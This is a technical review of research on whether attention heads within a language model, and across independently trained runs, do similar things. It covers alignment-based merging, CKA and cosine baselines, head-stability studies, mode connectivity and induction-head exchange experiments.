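In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the key and value vectors of different heads. They wanted to convert a standard model to grouped-query attention, which requires merging the keys and values of several heads. They ran LLaMA2-7B on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens and recorded each head's 128-dimensional keys and values. For every pair of heads in a layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between the two heads' vectors over all token positions. The vast majority of pairs were almost orthogonal.

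They then used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation or reflection that brings one head's value vectors closest to another's. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the two heads' value vectors, one row per token, with every row scaled to length 1. We want the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert_F$. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

$$X^\top Y = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top, \qquad R = P Q^\top$$

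With $N$ tokens, the average cosine after alignment is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{128} \sigma_k$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values in $\Sigma$. Linear CKA is closely related to this score. If $X$ and $Y$ were centred, the numerator of CKA would be the sum of the squares of the same singular values. CKA therefore gives more weight to the few directions that the heads share most strongly.

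For keys, Jin and colleagues fitted a separate rotation in each two-dimensional plane, because RoPE allows no other kind. This leaves 64 angles to fit, compared with 8,128 free parameters in a general rotation of 128 dimensions. RoPE rotates both heads' keys by the same angles at any given position, so the cosine between them is the same whether the keys are recorded before or after RoPE is applied.

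After alignment, keys and values were much more similar between heads. Jin and colleagues built each rotation and its correction into the head's own weights, so the model's function did not change.

### Similarity expected by chance

The low cosines before alignment are almost no evidence about whether the heads are similar. If we copy a head, randomly rotate the copy's value vectors, and adjust $W_O$ so that the head's output stays the same, the average cosine between the original and copied value vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. Rotating the keys by random angles in the 64 planes gives the same standard deviation if every plane contributes equally to the keys' length, and a larger one if a few planes dominate.

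The high cosines after alignment are also hard to interpret, because alignment picks the rotation that matches the vectors best, which raises the score even for unrelated data. With this many tokens, though, the fitting itself adds little. The best rotation for 262,144 independent pairs of random 128-dimensional vectors would give an average cosine of only about 0.02.

The shared residual stream matters far more, as it does for CKA. For two heads with random weights that read a stream varying equally in $D$ directions, the average cosine after alignment would be roughly:

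| Directions in the stream | Random value heads | Random key heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Real residual streams vary much more in some directions than in others, so random value heads in a real model could look very similar after alignment. Alignment increases the similarity of keys much less because it can adjust only 64 angles.

However, Jin and colleagues did not centre the vectors, so a constant component can raise the similarity scores for both keys and values. Suppose that in each of two heads, every vector is the sum of a fixed vector of length 0.8, specific to that head, and a perpendicular part of length 0.6 that varies between tokens. We can then rotate one fixed vector onto the other and get an average cosine of at least 0.64, even if the varying parts have nothing in common. For keys, this also requires the two fixed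 vectors to have similar lengths in each plane. CKA avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first.

Like CKA scores, these scores therefore need to be compared with scores from random heads. Comparing the scores for the same heads before and after alignment shows only that the original coordinates obscured any similarity.

### Merging the aligned heads

The merging experiment tests whether alignment is useful. LLaMA2-7B has 32 key heads and 32 value heads in each layer. Jin and colleagues reduced these to 16, 8 or 4 of each by dividing the heads into groups and averaging the key matrices and the value matrices separately within each group. They gradually moved the model from the original matrices to the averages while training continued. Each query head kept its own query and output matrices.

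They tried grouping neighbouring heads, heads with similar keys, or heads with similar values. To find groups of similar heads, they swapped random pairs of heads between groups and kept the swaps that raised the total similarity after alignment. They also fitted the rotations in two ways, using either cosines or distances between vectors that had not been rescaled.

The original model, after fine-tuning on the training sets of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, had an average accuracy of 85.48% on their test questions. The merged models scored as follows, with the cosine result first and the distance result second in each pair:

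| Key-value heads | No alignment | Neighbouring heads | Grouped by keys | Grouped by values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.60 | 86.08 / 86.16 | 85.53 / 85.68 | 85.28 / 86.35 |
| 8 | 81.65 | 84.01 / 84.54 | 84.24 / 83.94 | 80.32 / 84.42 |
| 4 | 77.03 | 81.53 / 81.77 | 81.66 / 80.37 | 82.17 / 82.36 |

With 4 heads, alignment raised the average from 77.03% to as much as 82.36%. These averages weight every test question equally, and just over half of the questions come from one benchmark, HellaSwag. Weighting the eight benchmarks equally gives 73.5% and 78.0%, a slightly smaller gain.

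Only one aligned model, which had 8 heads grouped by the cosine similarity of their values, did worse than its baseline, scoring 80.32%. Jin and colleagues suggest that errors from the transformation may build up when grouping fails to help. In a smaller model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, every aligned version did better than its baseline. The best version with 4 heads scored 65.71%, compared with 59.55% for the baseline and 71.37% for the unmerged model.

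Most of the benefit does not depend on finding similar heads. In LLaMA2-7B with 4 heads, aligning neighbouring heads gained 4.74 of the 5.33 points, even though the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. With 8 heads, grouping neighbouring heads gave the best result.

Alignment can help even when heads do different things, because the average of nearly orthogonal vectors is much shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, the average of eight orthogonal vectors of length 1 has length 0.35. If alignment raises the cosine between every pair to 0.5, the average has length 0.75. The merged head then starts with a stronger signal, which may make it easier to train.

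Training also makes it hard to tell how much the original heads had in common. The unmerged model was fine-tuned on 37.2 million tokens, while the models with 4 heads trained on 279 million. With 16 heads, five of the six aligned models beat the unmerged one, probably because of the extra training. The unaligned baselines got the same amount of training as the aligned models, so the results are good evidence that alignment helps merging. They are much weaker evidence that the heads did the same job before merging.

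### CKA between single heads

Few published studies seem to measure CKA between the outputs of single heads. Studies that use CKA on language models usually compare whole layers or parts of layers. For example, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compares 11 sites in each layer, but joins all the heads at each site. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) uses CKA to compare a video model with versions of itself that keep only half of their heads. In deep layers, keeping the most important half preserved the representations much better than keeping the least important half. This shows how much those heads contribute together, but not whether any two are alike.

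*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) is the study closest to this question. A Differential Transformer gives each head two attention patterns and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, so a head can give some tokens negative weight. Kong and colleagues trained a small Differential Transformer and a standard Llama-type model on the same data, then used CKA to compare the value-projected features of individual heads. Their heat maps show lower similarity between heads in the Differential Transformer, which they interpret as reduced redundancy, but they report no numerical scores or chance baseline.

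Differential Transformers usually have half as many heads, each twice as wide, but this seems unlikely to explain their lower CKA. The CKA baseline for random heads rises with width, from 0.39 at 64 to 0.56 at 128 when the stream has an effective dimension of 100. Kong and colleagues also trained a standard model with fewer, wider heads, and its attention patterns were less diverse than those of the Differential Transformer. The lower CKA could still come from the subtraction cancelling something that most heads share, such as attention to uninformative tokens. The rest of the heads' outputs might be no more different from one another than they were without the subtraction.

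Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, a way to add a similar mechanism to an existing model. It replaces a head's averaged values $O$ with

$$O' = O - \lambda\, O W_D = O\,(I - \lambda W_D)$$

where $W_D$ is a learned matrix and $\lambda$ a learned number. CKA between heads fell after this change, and the researchers conclude that the heads had become more functionally diverse. But $W_O$ comes next, so a standard head could have exactly the same effect by keeping $O$ and using $(I - \lambda W_D)W_O$ as its output matrix. Any fall in CKA that comes from this extra matrix therefore depends on where we divide the head's computation, and comparing written outputs would avoid the problem. DEX also trains the keys, values and output matrices, so some of the fall may reflect real changes in what the heads do.

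*ReCalKV* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses stored keys by using CKA to put similar key heads into groups of four. It replaces each group's keys with a shorter shared vector, from which the model reconstructs each head's keys. The paper describes CKA as comparing the heads' representations, but its algorithm calculates CKA from the key weights alone. In a test on LLaMA-2-7B at 80% compression, grouping by CKA improved average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks from 49.0% to 52.3% and reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.34 to 9.01. Without compression, the perplexity was 5.47.

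This is some evidence that CKA can find heads that read similar directions. It does not show that the grouped heads compute similar keys, because each head has its own matrix for reconstructing keys from the shared vector.

*DynaCalKV* (Nguyen and Dang, 2026) lets the size of the groups vary. In SmolLM2-1.7B, 38 of 768 key heads remained on their own, as did 17 of 128 in Llama-3.2-1B and 59 key heads in Qwen1.5-1.8B. These counts do not measure how many heads lack a close match, because the method chooses the number of groups to reduce compression error rather than by applying a similarity threshold.

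Nguyen and Dang suggest that Qwen has more ungrouped heads because its heads are 128 wide, compared with 64 in the other two models, and wider heads tend to be less similar. They do not report the CKA scores needed to test this. By chance alone, CKA should be higher for wider heads, so some other difference between the models may be responsible.

Their compression results also suggest that heads in a group can contain different information that the model needs. Compared with groups of four, the flexible groups lowered Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy on short tasks by only 0.15 points. On long texts, its average score fell by 8 points, and its score on one question-answering task fell from 56.4 to 37.4. In this model, several query heads already share each key head, which may leave less redundancy to remove. The flexible method also stored 18% fewer key parameters, so the drop may come from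 stronger compression as well as from the grouping.

*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) recorded the highest attention weight that each of 72 heads gave to any patch of each image, then correlated these values between heads. Some similar heads were at different depths. This measure ignores which patch received the highest weight, so two heads can appear similar while attending to different patches. *SHViT* (2024) averaged the cosine similarity between head outputs in each layer and measured how removing heads changed accuracy. It reports considerable redundancy in the later stages of a vision transformer, while removing heads in the early stages hurt accuracy more. Because the cosines compare outputs before $W_O$, they depend on the heads' internal coordinates, unlike the removal results.

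### What individual heads write

*HydraHead* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B. Similarities varied widely within a layer, and most layers had at least one pair that was nearly orthogonal. It concludes that heads in a layer are not redundant copies of each other. But a layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, so many could be similar even if one is nearly orthogonal.

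A second, more informative measurement in the same study converted each head's contribution into scores for possible next tokens. The 16 heads of a mid-to-late layer favoured many different tokens, and the resulting probability distributions differed strongly between heads. This comparison does not depend on internal coordinates, and it would distinguish a head from its sign-flipped copy.

Heads with the same role can also differ in how they match tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad range of text and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often matched exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for instance between words with the same meaning in different languages. One head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after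 "dream", because the words share a vowel sound. It then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so it differed only in the kind of match that determined where it attended.

We would expect the written outputs of such a pair to agree where there is an exact match and differ where there is only a rhyme. If exact matches are much more common in the test texts than rhymes alone, the heads could look like near-duplicates.

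Luger and colleagues also found a head with three apparently unrelated jobs. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. It also connects the tokens that make up a long word, and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. Another head might share only one of these jobs, so a comparison should score each job separately. A single CKA score over all the text would depend on how often each job occurs and how much the head's output varies during each job.

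## Heads in separately trained models

If we train two models that differ only in their random starting weights, any similarity between their heads must come from the data, architecture or training method they share. We can't run this test on heads within one model, because they read from the same residual stream and adapt to one another during training.

The test needs a way to match heads between the two models, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Layers have an order, so a natural approach is to match each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other model.

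### Searching for counterparts

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026) did this for 26 configurations of small GPT-type models. Of these, 24 cover every combination of layer count (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), training algorithm (Adam or AdamW), and whether the model has MLP layers, which process each token separately. The other two are GPT2-small trained with each algorithm. The researchers trained 50 models of each smaller configuration on 2 billion tokens, and 5 of each GPT2-small configuration on 9 billion, for a total of 1,210.

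They picked one run as the anchor and compared each of its heads with every head in the same layer of another run. To compare two heads on a prompt, they wrote each attention pattern as one long list of numbers and took the cosine between the lists. They averaged this over 100 prompts, kept the highest average that any head in the other run achieved, and repeated the search for all the other runs. The stability of head $h$ is therefore

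$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\!\big(A_h(p),\,A^{(n)}_{j}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $n$ is one of the other runs, $j$ is a head in the same layer of that run, and $p$ is a prompt. Because it uses attention patterns, the measure does not depend on any arbitrary coordinates.

In the 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model.

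When the researchers searched every layer of the other run for each head's best match, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads' best match was still at the same depth, though middle-layer heads more often had theirs in a neighbouring layer.

### What a stability of 0.70 means

A cosine of 0.70 can be strong or weak evidence of similarity, depending on how sharply the heads attend. If two heads always put all their attention on a single token, and it is the same token 70% of the time, their cosine is 0.70, which would be very unlikely by chance in a long text. But two heads that spread their attention evenly over all the available tokens have a cosine of 1, even if they have nothing else in common.

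Untrained heads are closer to the second case. We can estimate from the smaller models' published starting settings that an untrained head's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.64, which makes its attention fairly even. On a text of 40 tokens, two untrained heads from different runs would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, even without a search for the best match. This is higher than layer 5's score after training. The dip in the middle layers could therefore come from heads attending more sharply there, rather than from the runs having less in common.

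Part of the similarity also arises because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In every head, the first token must therefore give all its attention to itself. The next few tokens have few tokens to attend to, so their rows of the attention pattern contain large numbers in every head. If each token in a 40-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first four rows make up almost half of the pattern's squared length.

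Taking the best match raises the score further. Suppose a head's scores with unrelated heads in another run are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 scores would then average 0.64, the best of 16 would average 0.68, and the best of all 64 heads in an 8-layer model would average 0.73. This may explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was modestly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. The researchers attribute the rise in scores when searching across layers to the larger pool of candidates.

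The matches also don't have to be one-to-one. If all 8 heads in a layer of the anchor run resembled one head in the other run, they would all get high scores, even if the other run had 7 more heads with no counterpart.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* also reports that middle-layer heads are the least similar to other heads in their own layer. This is closely connected to their low stability. When all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any head in the same layer of another run is a good match for each of them, so they look stable whether or not each has a counterpart of its own.

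It would help to compare each head's best match score with its average score for the other heads in that layer. A large difference would show that the head has a specific counterpart, which a high score alone does not show. Scoring the matches on new prompts would also remove much of the upward bias from picking the highest score.

Even a convincing match would show only that the heads attend to similar positions, because a copy of a head with its output sign-flipped still has a stability of 1 with the original. The study did compare head outputs in one analysis, a two-dimensional map of heads from all the runs and configurations. The researchers calculated the distances between each head's outputs on different prompts, then placed heads with similar tables of distances close together.

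Heads clustered by relative depth on this map, and the researchers conclude that depth determines a head's functional role more than the specific configuration does. But here too, a sign-flipped head has the same table of distances as the original. Heads at similar depths may also have similar tables because they read similar residual streams, even if they use them differently.

### Prompt length, weight decay and ablation

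Stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. The researchers tested this by cutting the same 20 prompts to 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens, which makes the runs diverge.

However, the cosine between two fixed ways of attending can also fall with length. Take one head that always attends to the current token and another that spreads its attention evenly. On a text of $n$ tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

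$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\Big)}$$

The similarity falls from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50 tokens, although neither head has changed its behaviour. For two heads, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token, it falls from 0.20 to 0.02. So some of the fall would happen even if longer prompts revealed nothing new about the heads.

The comparison of Adam and AdamW has a similar problem, because only the AdamW runs used weight decay. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers and in all the models without MLP layers. It made little difference to the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. Models trained with the two algorithms typically predicted text about equally well.

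The researchers had tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Across the 18 configurations with at least 4 layers, the correlation between the average size of a layer's query matrices and its stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. They also report correlations for the 2-layer models, but these are always 1 or −1 because each is computed from only two points. Since the size of $W_Q$ alone is arbitrary, the size of the QK product would be a better measure.

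If weight decay makes the QK products smaller, attention scores will vary less and attention will become more even. This raises the cosine between any two heads, whether or not they are counterparts. AdamW may also make the runs learn more similar heads, but the best-match scores can't distinguish these explanations. For GPT2-small, the published settings also list a learning rate twice as high for AdamW as for Adam, which further complicates the comparison. The smaller models avoid this problem because their learning rates are the same.

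Attention patterns don't depend on the value vectors, so this experiment can't show whether weight decay also makes those more alike between runs.

Finally, the researchers tested whether unstable heads matter by setting each head's output in the anchor run to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. They then correlated this damage with stability within each layer. They describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy", with a negative overall trend, and conclude that unstable heads become more important in later layers.

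This is weak evidence. With 8 heads in a layer, even a correlation of 0.7 would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance, and all the heads come from a single run of each configuration. The trend could also come from a few heads in the later layers that give nearly all their attention to the first token. Such heads are easy to match in another run, and removing them usually does little harm, so they could produce a negative correlation even if a head's importance were otherwise unrelated to how hard it is for training to reproduce.

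### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Two models could divide the same computation differently among their heads and still have similar residual streams. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads. But it measures the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine of attention patterns. These are different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily indicate greater similarity than a cosine of 0.7.

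CKA between residual streams is also high by default, because both models process the same tokens. If both models assign every token a random embedding of width 512, and the text consists of 100 equally common tokens, the linear CKA between their embeddings is about 0.84, by the earlier estimate for random linear maps. This figure does not apply directly to the study, which used a nonlinear version of CKA. But that version also has a default similarity, because it compares tables of distances, and the two tables are nearly the same if all the inputs are about equally far apart in both models.

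A fairer comparison would use the same measure throughout. The grammar study by Schulz and colleagues does this for attention layers and MLP layers. They trained 30 runs of very small transformers on artificial languages and calculated linear CKA between corresponding layers for all 435 pairs of runs. For a language resembling Python code, the averages were:

| Model | Training | Attention layers | MLP layers |
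|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Full language only | 0.249 | 0.535 |
| Two layers | Part of the language first | 0.303 | 0.511 |
| Four layers | Full language only | 0.249 | 0.469 |
| Four layers | Part of the language first | 0.323 | 0.491 |

The two-layer results come from the experiment with 20 epochs of training on part of the language, and the four-layer results from the one with 10. On this common scale, attention layers are less similar between runs than MLP layers. This may be partly because the two types of layer use different information. An MLP layer processes the vector at the current position, which contains the token that both models have just received. An attention layer also combines information from other positions, and the two models may attend to different positions.

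The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms without a baseline from untrained models. At a width of 20, the standard for the two-layer models, random embeddings of 20 equally common tokens would have a CKA of about 0.5. The MLP scores are close to this, but the comparison is rough because the real tokens are not equally common and the layers do more than pass on embeddings.

These scores are also weak evidence about single heads. Each one compares the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so two runs could get a low score even if most heads had counterparts in the other run. The listed four-layer configuration has a width of 8 and four heads per layer, so each head has only 2 dimensions. Heads in larger models may be much better able to develop a recognisable role.

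Schulz and colleagues found that training on part of the language first made the attention layers more alike across runs, although every run had different starting weights. This was true even on sentences from the full language, which these models had trained on for fewer epochs. The order of the training data can therefore affect how similar the runs become, and heads that look alike in two runs of one training recipe might look less alike under another.

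*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) found an earlier example of this contrast between similar heads and dissimilar layers. It compared several early language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, on the same sentences. One measure used Jensen–Shannon divergence to match each head with the most similar head in a layer of another model, then averaged the results. Another joined the attention weights of all the heads in a layer and calculated CKA between layers.

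The first measure showed more similarity between models than the second did. Wu and colleagues conclude that different models contain pairs of heads that behave alike, even though their whole collections of heads differ. That may be true, but only the first measure picks the best match, and the two have different scales, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between heads and the residual stream.

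The models also had fairly similar representations according to CKA, but their individual neurons were very different. We would expect this if the models store similar information in different coordinates. The models also differ in training data and objectives, so the study can't isolate the effect of starting weights. Even untrained models were more similar within a family than between families, which shows that the architecture alone produces some similarity.

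### When and where previous-token heads appear

We can also choose a role in advance and look for heads that fill it in each run, instead of searching for the best match. Trott did this for heads that attend to the previous token in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). He examined Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using nine runs with different seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head at 16 checkpoints, he measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it in sentences from ten English stories.

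In nearly every run, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted the highest score of any head at each checkpoint and correlated these curves between runs. The correlations averaged 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

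These curves plot the highest head score at each checkpoint, which could come from a different head each time. They show that every run develops at least one head with this pattern, at about the same time. Since the correlation is almost as high between models of different sizes, the timing seems to depend mostly on the data and the task, which all the models share.

The heads' location was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Results across sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but Trott describes the overall consistency of position as relatively low.

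If a previous-token head forms in layer 3 of one run and layer 4 of another, a study that compares heads only within the same layer would miss the match. Such shifts probably don't explain most of the instability that *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports, because allowing matches in any layer barely raised its stability scores.

Trott acknowledges that he examined only attention patterns, not what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. Previous-token heads from two runs might have similar attention patterns even if only one of them writes the information that an induction head needs.

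Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, came closer to testing what heads do. They looked for heads that help Pythia models understand ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, one head gave an average of 76% of the noun's attention to the word that determined its meaning. The head's attention to that word rose during training at about the same time as the model's ability to distinguish the meanings. Removing the identified heads made the model worse at distinguishing them.

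The analysis of how these heads develop also held up in the smallest model's other seeds. But the main experiments, including the removals, focus on one run of each model, so they don't show that the heads in different runs have the same effect. The heads' role is also uncertain. In the original sentences, the helpful word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would appear to respond to meaning. When Rivière and Trott changed the helpful word's position and part of speech, the smallest model's heads were only partly robust. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads still attended to the helpful word after these changes.

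### Aligning two models and averaging them

We can also test how much of the difference between two runs is only a difference in coordinates by aligning the coordinates, averaging the two models' weights and checking whether the averaged model still works.

Averaging two models' weights without aligning them first can fail even if the models are equivalent. Suppose one model has a head with matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the other has the same head with $-W_V$ and $-W_O$. The OV products are equal, but the averaged matrices are zero, so the averaged head outputs zero.

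Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two models and $L$ is the loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

For example, if two models have losses of 3.0 and 3.2 and the model made by averaging their weights has a loss of 3.5, the barrier is at least 0.4. Two models are linearly mode connected when their losses are similar and the barrier between them is close to zero.

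Earlier attempts at alignment mostly reordered neurons, which often leaves a substantial barrier between transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used more of the symmetries. They estimated a single rotation between the two residual streams, reordered the neurons in each MLP layer, and matched the heads in each attention layer. The cost of matching head $i$ in one model with head $j$ in the other was

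$$C_{ij}=\big\lVert \mathrm{QK}_i^{A}-\mathrm{QK}_j^{B}\big\rVert_F^2+\big\lVert \mathrm{OV}_i^{A}-\mathrm{OV}_j^{B}\big\rVert_F^2$$

after the rotation had put both models' products in the same coordinates. They then chose the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost. This has two advantages over comparing attention patterns. It takes account of what heads write as well as where they attend, and it doesn't let several heads share one counterpart. A disadvantage is that the cost adds raw squared distances, so if the QK products are much larger than the OV products, they will mostly determine the matches.

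In another version, Theus and colleagues started from these matches and adjusted the transformations to reduce the task loss directly. They report low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models, and describe this as the first such result for these architectures.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent distance between runs comes from symmetries. It also suggests that the matched heads do similar things, because averaging heads that do different things should usually make the model worse. Suppose one head gives a score of 6 to one token in a 40-token text and 0 to the rest, so that the token gets 91% of the attention. Its partner in the other model does the same with a different token. If we average their QK products, each of the two tokens gets a score of 3 and 26% of the attention, and the other 38 tokens share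 nearly half. A layer with many important heads matched this badly would probably not give a barrier near zero.

But the barrier can be zero even when the aligned models' weights still differ in ways that have little effect on the loss. Symmetries would account for the whole difference between the original models only if the weights coincided after alignment. Heads that contribute little could be matched with completely different heads without raising the barrier. The loss is also an average over the test data, so a head that matters only on rare texts could lose its function in the averaged model and barely change the loss.

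Adjusting the transformations to lower the loss can produce a good path between the models without pairing the most similar heads. Theus and colleagues also found that "soft" reorderings, which mix several neurons instead of matching them one-to-one, can improve the results further. These mixtures preserve the model's function only approximately, so the extra improvement isn't evidence that exact symmetries explain the difference between runs.

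## Experiments that exchange heads or fix the task in advance

A similarity score compares what two heads produce, but it doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses those outputs. To test that, researchers remove a head, swap part of it with part of another head, or feed one model's vectors into another model, and measure how the predictions change. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024) used ablation to check several similarity measures, including CKA and Procrustes. All of them were more sensitive to what a linear classifier could decode from a representation than to how well the network performed.

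Interventions can also mislead. Suppose two identical heads write the same signal, and later layers respond if they receive it from either one. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so each looks useless, although the model needs at least one of them. Exchanging two heads that don't matter also changes nothing, so an exchange is informative only alongside a control in which some other replacement harms the model.

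### Exchanging parts of induction heads

An induction head finds its target by searching the records left by a previous-token head for one that matches the current token. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested whether induction heads in the same model can use each other's QK products for this search, using ten models from GPT2-small to Gemma2-9B.

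To find the heads, they gave each model a block of 25 random tokens followed by a copy of it, and ranked all heads by how strongly they showed each of the two attention patterns. From the top-ranked heads, they kept those whose weights fitted together. They judged the fit by combining an induction head's QK product with a previous-token head's OV product and checking for large values along the diagonal of the result. This left 6 to 10 induction heads and 1 to 10 previous-token heads per model.

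They then permuted the QK products among the induction heads and left the OV products in place. In a separate experiment, they permuted the OV products among the previous-token heads. As a control, each experiment also replaced the same products with products from random heads outside the list. The models had to predict the third copy of a random segment after seeing two copies. Permuting within the list lowered the probability of the correct token mildly, while the random replacements lowered it a lot. Results were similar for copying words into capitals, indirect object identification, and sorting words into categories from examples in the prompt.

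This is good evidence that the heads find their targets in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence that they write similar things. Take two induction heads in the same layer, with attention patterns $A_1$ and $A_2$ and OV products $C_1$ and $C_2$. Exchanging their QK products changes the layer's output by

$$(A_2 - A_1)\,X\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

where $X$ contains the residual-stream vectors. If the two patterns are the same, the change is zero whatever the heads write. On repeated random text we should expect nearly identical patterns, because Song and colleagues picked the heads for attending in this way. The exchange would then work even if one head promoted the token it attends to and the other suppressed it. Exchanging the OV products within a layer wouldn't help, since it produces exactly the same new pairs of patterns and OV products. To test what the heads write, we would have to overwrite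 one OV product with the other, which changes the output by $A_2 X (C_1 - C_2)$.

Exchanging QK products between layers is a stricter test than exchanging them within a layer. The ten induction heads in GPT2-small are spread over layers 5 to 9, so an exchange often moves a QK product to a layer where the residual stream has changed. If the head still attends to the right token, information about the previous token must be stored in similar directions in both layers.

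The tests are also weaker in some of the ten models. Falcon-7B has only one previous-token head on the list, so permuting the OV products changes nothing. In Mistral-7B, the six induction heads come from two layers, and the three in each layer share a single key head because the model uses grouped-query attention. Exchanging two of these induction heads within a layer therefore exchanges only their queries.

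### A shared subspace

To explain the result, Song and colleagues propose that the previous-token heads all write their records into one low-dimensional subspace and that the induction heads all read from it. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis.

They also describe an idealised case, which is easy to work through. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the directions that identify a token, and let the columns of $V$ do the same for the shared subspace. Suppose every previous-token head has the OV product $UV^\top$ and every induction head has the QK product $UV^\top$. A token with the vector $e$ leaves the record $e\,UV^\top$ at the next position. When a later token $e'$ looks for a match, its score with that record is

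$$(e'\,UV^\top)(e\,UV^\top)^\top = (e'U)(eU)^\top$$

because $V^\top V$ is the identity. If the token vectors have similar lengths, the score is highest when $e'$ and $e$ are the same token. All the heads of one kind have the same product here, so we can exchange them freely.

Sharing a subspace would not be enough for an exchange to succeed. If one induction head had the QK product $URV^\top$, where $R$ is a rotation, it would read from the same subspace, but its score would be $(e'U)R(eU)^\top$ and it could match the wrong tokens. The successful exchanges therefore suggest that the subspace also encodes each token the same way across heads, which no measure of overlap between subspaces could show.

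To test the subspace itself, Song and colleagues stacked the induction heads' QK products and extracted the strongest directions on the key side. They used 50 of the 768 directions in GPT2-small and about 5% of the directions in the other models. They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores. Accuracy on the copying task fell mildly when those heads could use only the part of each key that came from the subspace, and collapsed when they could use only the rest. The mild loss is the more impressive result because it means that 36 heads in GPT2-small could do most of the copying with a small fraction of the directions available to them.

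The effect of an intervention depends on the text used to test the model. Song and colleagues also removed 50 induction heads from several models and tested the models on indirect object identification. The models still did well with ordinary names, but with names like "&^" and "#$", accuracy fell much further than it did after removing 50 random heads. They suggest that the models can use memorised facts on familiar prompts but need the induction heads on unfamiliar ones.

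The effect of removing heads also depends on how many we remove. Llama3-70B solved 89% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Removing its top 100 induction heads didn't lower the score, which was 92%, but removing the top 250 lowered it to 51%. With 250 random heads removed, the model still solved 87%.

### Same pattern, opposite effect

Much of what researchers know about heads substituting for each other comes from the first detailed study of indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT2-small predicts "Mary" in the earlier example, where "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, and found a circuit of 26 heads. The task is still a common test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

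Their main method was path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the final output with its contribution on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They left the other heads' outputs unchanged. If the replacement greatly changed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", the head directly affected the choice between them.

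Three heads clearly favoured the correct name. These "name movers" attend strongly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by applying each head's OV product to the representation of a name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

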